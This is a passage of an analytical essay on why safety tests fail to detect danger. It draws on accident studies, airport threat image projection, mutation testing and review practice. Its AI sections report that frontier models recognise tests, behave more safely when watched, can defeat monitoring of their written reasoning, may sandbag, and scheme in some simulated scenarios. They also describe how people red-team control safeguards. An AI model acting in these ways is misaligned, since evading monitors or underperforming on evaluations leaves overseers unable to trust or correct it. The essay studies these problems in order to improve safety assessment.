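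The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case was decisive. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited it, but DeepMind's safety framework called the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the next major model, says that the company did not connect these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk. This suggests that the tests were not decisive, at least by then.

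The reviewers deliberately set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. This gave the reviewers a bias of their own. People who look for faults in a long argument will find some whether or not its conclusion is true, so the number they found is weak evidence. The overlap between the tests is stronger evidence because anyone can check it.

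### When models stop failing the tests

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities holds only until the model gains them, and developers are working to add them. For example, a coding assistant is more useful if it notices and fixes a setting that is blocking its work than if it gives up. The reviewers wanted the safety case to include a description of the behaviour that would invalidate it.

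In early 2025, Transformer quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The prediction was somewhat early for stealth and awareness. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the 11 awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, and concluded that the model still lacked the necessary skills. Google had used five stealth tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the stealth totals are not directly comparable.

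Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. But it did much worse than they did on one of the two stealth tests where Gemini 2.5 Pro had matched people. The lower score might be due to chance, a change in training or sandbagging, and the score alone can't show which.

Google also relied on the inability argument when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. It replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't capable enough of stealth and awareness. That is a claim about real use, and the reviewers later found only weak support for that kind of claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

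Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still treats a model below all its capability thresholds as acceptable, on the grounds that it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The framework now also covers models with enough stealth and awareness that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. Google will regularly assess the remaining risk from these models, and may consider how they tend to behave and how good the defences against them are.

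Google may already need those other arguments. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google could not rule out that its October 2026 model, Argon, had reached various thresholds, which may not include the one for stealth and awareness. thezvi adds that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models and can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive, though doing so somewhat reduces its performance on hard tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments of the model's alignment and the risk of losing control of it, as well as tests of its abilities.

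Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that once a model can do dangerous things, developers have to argue that it can't do them while people are watching it very closely. To test that, people, often with help from AI, play the part of a model trying to defeat the safeguards. A failed attack is good evidence only if the attackers are about as resourceful as the model would be.

The other option is to argue that the model is unlikely to try. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor tried to provoke them. Gemini 3 models also showed more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test and usually behaved more safely when they did, so the rate of misbehaviour in real use could be higher.

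## Why competent organisations accept such evidence, and what improves it

Specialists wrote DeepMind's safety case, and most of the engineers who accepted weak evidence at Boeing, BP and NASA were also specialists. In all four accidents that Rae and Alexander studied, senior managers expressed concern about safety and asked for reassurance, which their organisations provided.

Rae and Alexander argue that most safety work is meant both to find danger and to demonstrate safety. A project needs the demonstration to go ahead, so people can forget that the work might reveal a danger. They may even plan the schedule on the assumption that it won't.

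### The seven conditions

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make this more likely.

| Condition | How it weakens the evidence | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong prior belief in safety | People blame a bad result on the test, because they think a fault in the system is less likely | On the day of the blowout, Deepwater Horizon held a ceremony for seven years without a lost-time incident |
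| Compliance as the aim | Completing a required task takes the place of finding out about the danger | NASA managers cared more that safety reviews took place than about what was in them |
| Success means finding nothing | People choose and interpret tests so as to demonstrate safety | During Columbia's last flight, managers worried about what the foam strike would do to the argument for later launches |
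| Desire for certainty and closure | Staff leave out doubts when managers want a clear answer | Officials told a minister about a "comprehensive risk assessment" of the insulation programme, but not that no outside expert had identified the risks |
| Too little capacity | People without the right skills or information produce work that only looks correct | The engineer who ran the Crater model on the foam strike had used it only twice before |
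| Separation from design and operations | Analysts don't know how people build or use the system | Nobody invited electricians to the insulation programme's consultation meetings |
| Difficulty of acting on bad news | A problem would mean delay, expense or embarrassment, so people look for support for what they already believe | Officials treated the insulation programme's start date as fixed |

### How strong the explanation is

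Rae and Alexander call these causes "cautious hypotheses", which seems right given how they found them. They chose disasters because investigators had documented them in depth, and they had no comparison group of organisations whose safety work was informative. They also say the conditions exist in many, perhaps most, organisations that run safety-critical systems. If so, finding one of these conditions is weak evidence that a particular test is blind. Suppose 20% of tests are blind, and a condition is present for 95% of blind tests and 80% of the others. Finding the condition should then raise the estimated probability that a test is blind from 20% to only about 23%.

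The accident reports are another weakness. Rae and Alexander accepted the investigators' claims about causes at face value, even though the investigators already knew the outcome. As evidence that compliance had replaced safety as the aim at Boeing, Rae and Alexander cite the NTSB's report on the 787, which uses the word "compliance" 58 times and "risk" only 18 times. But the NTSB was investigating how the FAA had certified the battery, and certification is largely a matter of compliance, so any report on the subject would probably use the word often.

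The conditions are also loose enough to fit cases that don't clearly meet them. Rae and Alexander found no sign that officials in the insulation programme particularly believed insulation was safe. The officials believed that state regulators would deal with any dangers. Rae and Alexander count this as strong prior belief, though it is a belief about who was responsible for safety. An investigator who interpreted the conditions this loosely could probably find most of the seven after any accident.

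Rae and Alexander also don't offer a way to catch probative blindness as it happens. They think its mechanisms, such as repeating a test until it passes, are visible only in hindsight, though they hope people will eventually learn to recognise the causes in time. This seems too pessimistic about repeated tests, since anyone on Deepwater Horizon could have counted the attempts at the time.

### Safety work in ordinary operation

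Rae has since argued that researchers should study ordinary work instead. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) call accidents the "most interesting and least useful" things to investigate. Accidents are rare and unusual by definition, and researchers can usually study them only through evidence that investigators have already filtered. Rae and his colleagues also complain that 20 years of academic work on safety cases has included almost no research on whether safety cases make systems safer.

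*Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022), which Rae co-wrote, is the kind of study he wants. It describes a trial of "Take 5" cards, on which workers tick boxes and list hazards before starting a task. On a construction project with about 80 people, managers enforced the cards, then made them optional, then banned them, and finally made them optional again, while a researcher watched how people worked. Workers completed about 101 cards a day under enforcement and about nine a day when the cards first became optional.

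The study found no evidence that the cards improved planning, made workers more alert or helped managers learn about hazards. The main reason may be that most workers filled them in ahead of time. The researcher found completed cards with future dates lying around the canteen. A card that a worker completes before seeing the site will look the same whatever hazards are there, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

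Workers tended to say the cards were useful for other people, such as novices or those doing riskier jobs. But workers in those jobs didn't find the cards helpful either, and experienced workers said they hadn't learned about safety that way themselves.

The trial covered one site, its data were too rough to reveal small effects, and it was too short to test whether the cards educate workers over several years. But it compared the same people doing similar work with and without the safety activity, which no accident report can do. It also supports the idea that compliance can become the aim. Before the trial, the company used completed cards as tickets in a monthly prize draw, although hardly anyone read them.

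Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that safety work is "primarily a performance" and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that line managers' objectives took priority over safety professionals' advice, and that the professionals often couldn't state an objective for their own tasks. Without one, it is hard to say what result would count as a failure.

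### The conditions at AI developers

Developers' publications document some of these conditions. Developers mostly evaluate their own models, although outside bodies such as AISI also test some of them before release. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared 11 months after the case, which DeepMind had expected to remain valid for about four months. The review could still improve later safety cases, but it came too late to affect the model's release.

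Fast release schedules make bad news harder to act on. METR reported that developers launched four leading models during one trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. This shows that developers release models quickly, but not that a release date has ever changed a safety verdict.

Capability thresholds can also make it convenient for developers to find nothing. Under Google's 2026 safety framework, if a model scores low on dangerous abilities, the company does not have to argue that the model is safe for other reasons. But developers do publish some inconvenient results. Google has said it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached various thresholds, and Anthropic reported reckless behaviour by Mythos 5.

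The evidence of strong prior belief is clearer. Anthropic kept its overall conclusion about Mythos 5.2 even though it thought its assessment of the model's behaviour had become weaker. To judge the remaining conditions, such as whether safety staff have enough contact with the people who train the models, someone would have to watch ordinary work inside these companies, as the researcher did on the building site.

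### Planting faults

Airport security staff rarely see a real bomb, so years of uneventful screening are little evidence that they would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The screeners know that the software exists but not which images it will alter. When they report a threat, the software shows whether it was planted. It also records every planted image they miss.

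Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The detection rate for these images rose to around 90%. In the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, screeners detected 79%.

Suppose screeners clear 95% of harmless bags. If they miss 10% of threats, clearing a bag has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of the bag being harmless. If they miss 21%, the ratio is only 4.5. The two miss rates aren't strictly comparable, because testers chose the items and hiding places for the covert tests. The 95% is an assumption, because this airport's software recorded how often screeners missed planted threats but not how often they stopped harmless bags.

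The scores were still useful for comparing screeners. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had about 1.46 times the average scorer's odds of passing a covert test. If an average scorer had a 79% chance of passing, theirs would be about 85%.

As the average score rose, however, it became harder to tell good screeners from poor ones. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. At that level, at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people rather than luck. Each screener had to see 159 planted images to reach it in the first six months and 324 in the last six, when 82% of screeners saw too few.

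The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have become familiar with the images. The average screener would have seen about 2,800 planted images in four years, drawn from two collections of roughly 1,000 each. Any one image would have come up only once or twice, so memory of particular images was probably not the main cause. But each collection showed the same items from four angles, and screeners may also have learned what a fake looks like.

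In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested how much an artificial look helps screeners spot planted images. They showed images from a European airport to 83 screeners. About one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners spotted these badly aligned items more easily, but the overall effect was small. Without them, the miss rate at the airport would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

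Regularly planting fake threats should also help screeners notice real ones, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely occur. The main drawbacks are that screeners spend time checking each bag again after finding a fake, and that old images have to be replaced. If an airport keeps its easy images for too long, nearly everyone gets a high score and the test becomes a formality. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

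Covert tests with real items avoid artificial images, but staff can still find out about them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that at some airports the test coordinator stood at the checkpoint, which may have warned screeners that a test was under way. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, then reviewed its covert tests and found the results too unreliable for national analysis. In March 2020 it introduced a new programme with specially trained teams, standard test items and a sample of airports. The public report omits the detection rates because they are secret.

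Programmers plant faults too, in a method called mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to a program, then runs the program's tests to see whether any fail. Suppose a battery charger's software should stop charging above 70°C, and the tests try 20°C and 90°C. If the tool changes the limit to 80°C, both tests still pass, so they can't detect the wrong limit, though a test at 75°C would. Tests are often judged by how many of a program's lines they run, but these two may well run every line and still miss the fault.

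The share of changes that the tests catch is a detection rate, but measuring it can take a lot of computing. If a set of tests takes a minute, running it on 1,000 altered versions takes nearly 17 hours. Some changes don't affect what the program does, and a person may have to identify them. Programmers can get a high detection rate without improving safety by writing tests that check for whatever the program does now, including its mistakes. The tool can alter only existing code, so it won't reveal a hazard that the designers forgot.

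Most safety reviewers see far fewer cases than an airport screener, so planting faults measures their detection rate less precisely. If a reviewer catches all ten planted errors, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 74% (0.05^(1/10)), so the reviewer could still be missing about one error in four.

### Criteria fixed in advance

A crew that decides what counts as a failure before a test will find it harder to change the standard after seeing the result. In the earlier example of the leaking well, a rule against unexplained repeats would have kept the likelihood ratio of a pass at 4.75 instead of letting it fall to 1.7.

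But fixed criteria didn't prevent these accidents. NASA had a written ban on debris and launched anyway. BP used a decision tree drawn up beforehand when it sent the cement bond log team home. For the 787's batteries, the FAA wrote nine special conditions that essentially required any failure to be harmless or extremely unlikely. Rae and Alexander note that rules of this kind emphasise the requirement much more than how the manufacturer should show that it has met it.

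Agreeing on a plan in advance can make a bad test harder to challenge. Once Boeing and the FAA had approved the certification plan, anyone who questioned the analysis would have had to argue that a process everyone had accepted was inadequate.

The criteria therefore need to cover the test as well as the system. For the battery, the criteria could have required five tests at 70°C in a realistic installation, with the design rejected if a second cell vented in any of them. Before testing starts, someone should also estimate how often a dangerous system would fail the test. If it would hardly ever fail, the criterion is useless, however firmly people stick to it.

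A fixed rule will sometimes stop a safe project. The strict test described at the start fails 5% of safe systems, which is 40 of the 800 in that example. An organisation that isn't prepared for this will be tempted to make an exception the first time it happens. The rule can also become a formality if the limit is so loose that nothing fails. One way to check for this is to apply the rule to past cases now known to have been dangerous. For example, NASA could have checked whether a proposed limit on debris would have failed STS-27R, which lost a tile and came close to disaster.

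There seems to be little direct evidence on how much fixed criteria improve safety. Rae and colleagues say their field lacks an empirical basis for preferring one way of managing safety over another.

### Reviewers who argue that the system is unsafe

Members of Columbia's Debris Assessment Team told investigators that people who raised contrary views about a mission's safety risked ridicule from colleagues and managers. Disagreeing should be easier for someone whose job is to argue that the system is unsafe.

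The evidence for this remedy is mostly examples. The reviewers who tried to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe to deploy found serious overlap between DeepMind's tests after roughly four person-months of work. No second group had neutral instructions, so we can't tell whether the reviewers succeeded because of their adversarial brief or because capable outsiders spent a long time on the problem. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same safety case with planted errors, telling only one group to argue against it, and counting the real errors and false alarms that each reports.

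Even a good objection does nothing unless it reaches people who can act on it. In 2025, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, sent undercover testers through airport checkpoints with simulated weapons or explosives, and they found serious weaknesses. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership.

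TSA had not formally responded nearly five months after the final report, although the deadline was 90 days. Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security secretary, had testified that all the recommendations had already been carried out, but the inspector general had received no evidence of this. Attackers could exploit a published weakness, which was a reason for secrecy, but TSA's leaders needed to know about the weakness to fix it.

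Adversarial review can also become a formality when everyone expects objections and nobody takes them seriously. Adversarial reviewers will object to safe systems too, so someone has to judge how good the objections are. A project team that answers each one with a sentence and carries on adds to the documentation but doesn't improve the evidence.

### Counting changed decisions

Rae and Alexander suggest counting how often safety work changes a decision. Before reading a safety review, managers could write down what they plan to do, then record afterwards whether they did something else.

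Suppose one system in five is unsafe and every failed test changes a decision. The strict test would then change 22% of decisions, and the lenient test 6%. The chance of no changes in 20 reviews would be 0.7% with the strict test and 29% with the lenient one. A review that couldn't fail any system would never change a decision, so 20 reviews in a row without a change would be a good reason to suspect that the review process was blind.

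The count is less informative in an industry where nearly every system is safe. If only one system in 100 is unsafe, even the strict test has a 30% chance of changing nothing in 20 reviews. A high count also does not mean the changes were useful. In the example with one unsafe system in five, two thirds of the systems that fail the lenient test are safe.

TSA's record shows the value of counting findings as well as changes. In 2008, GAO reported that TSA had no systematic process for considering the recommendations from its covert tests or recording why it accepted or rejected them. In 2015, TSA set up a process for dealing with system-wide weaknesses. Its inspectors submitted nine, but by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none. Officials sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

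The nine findings show that the tests revealed problems and that the difficulty was getting anyone to fix them. If we knew only that nothing had changed, we might conclude that the tests were blind.

Such a count is easy to keep, but people can improve it without improving safety, by making trivial changes or closing items on paper. In June 2019, TSA sent GAO new rules that required TSA to name someone responsible for each weakness within 60 days. GAO then marked its recommendation on deadlines as implemented, which was fair because it had asked only for deadlines and milestones. But anyone counting completed recommendations would have recorded progress without knowing whether TSA had fixed any weaknesses. It would be better to count a weakness as fixed only after testers repeat the covert test that exposed it and the screeners catch them.
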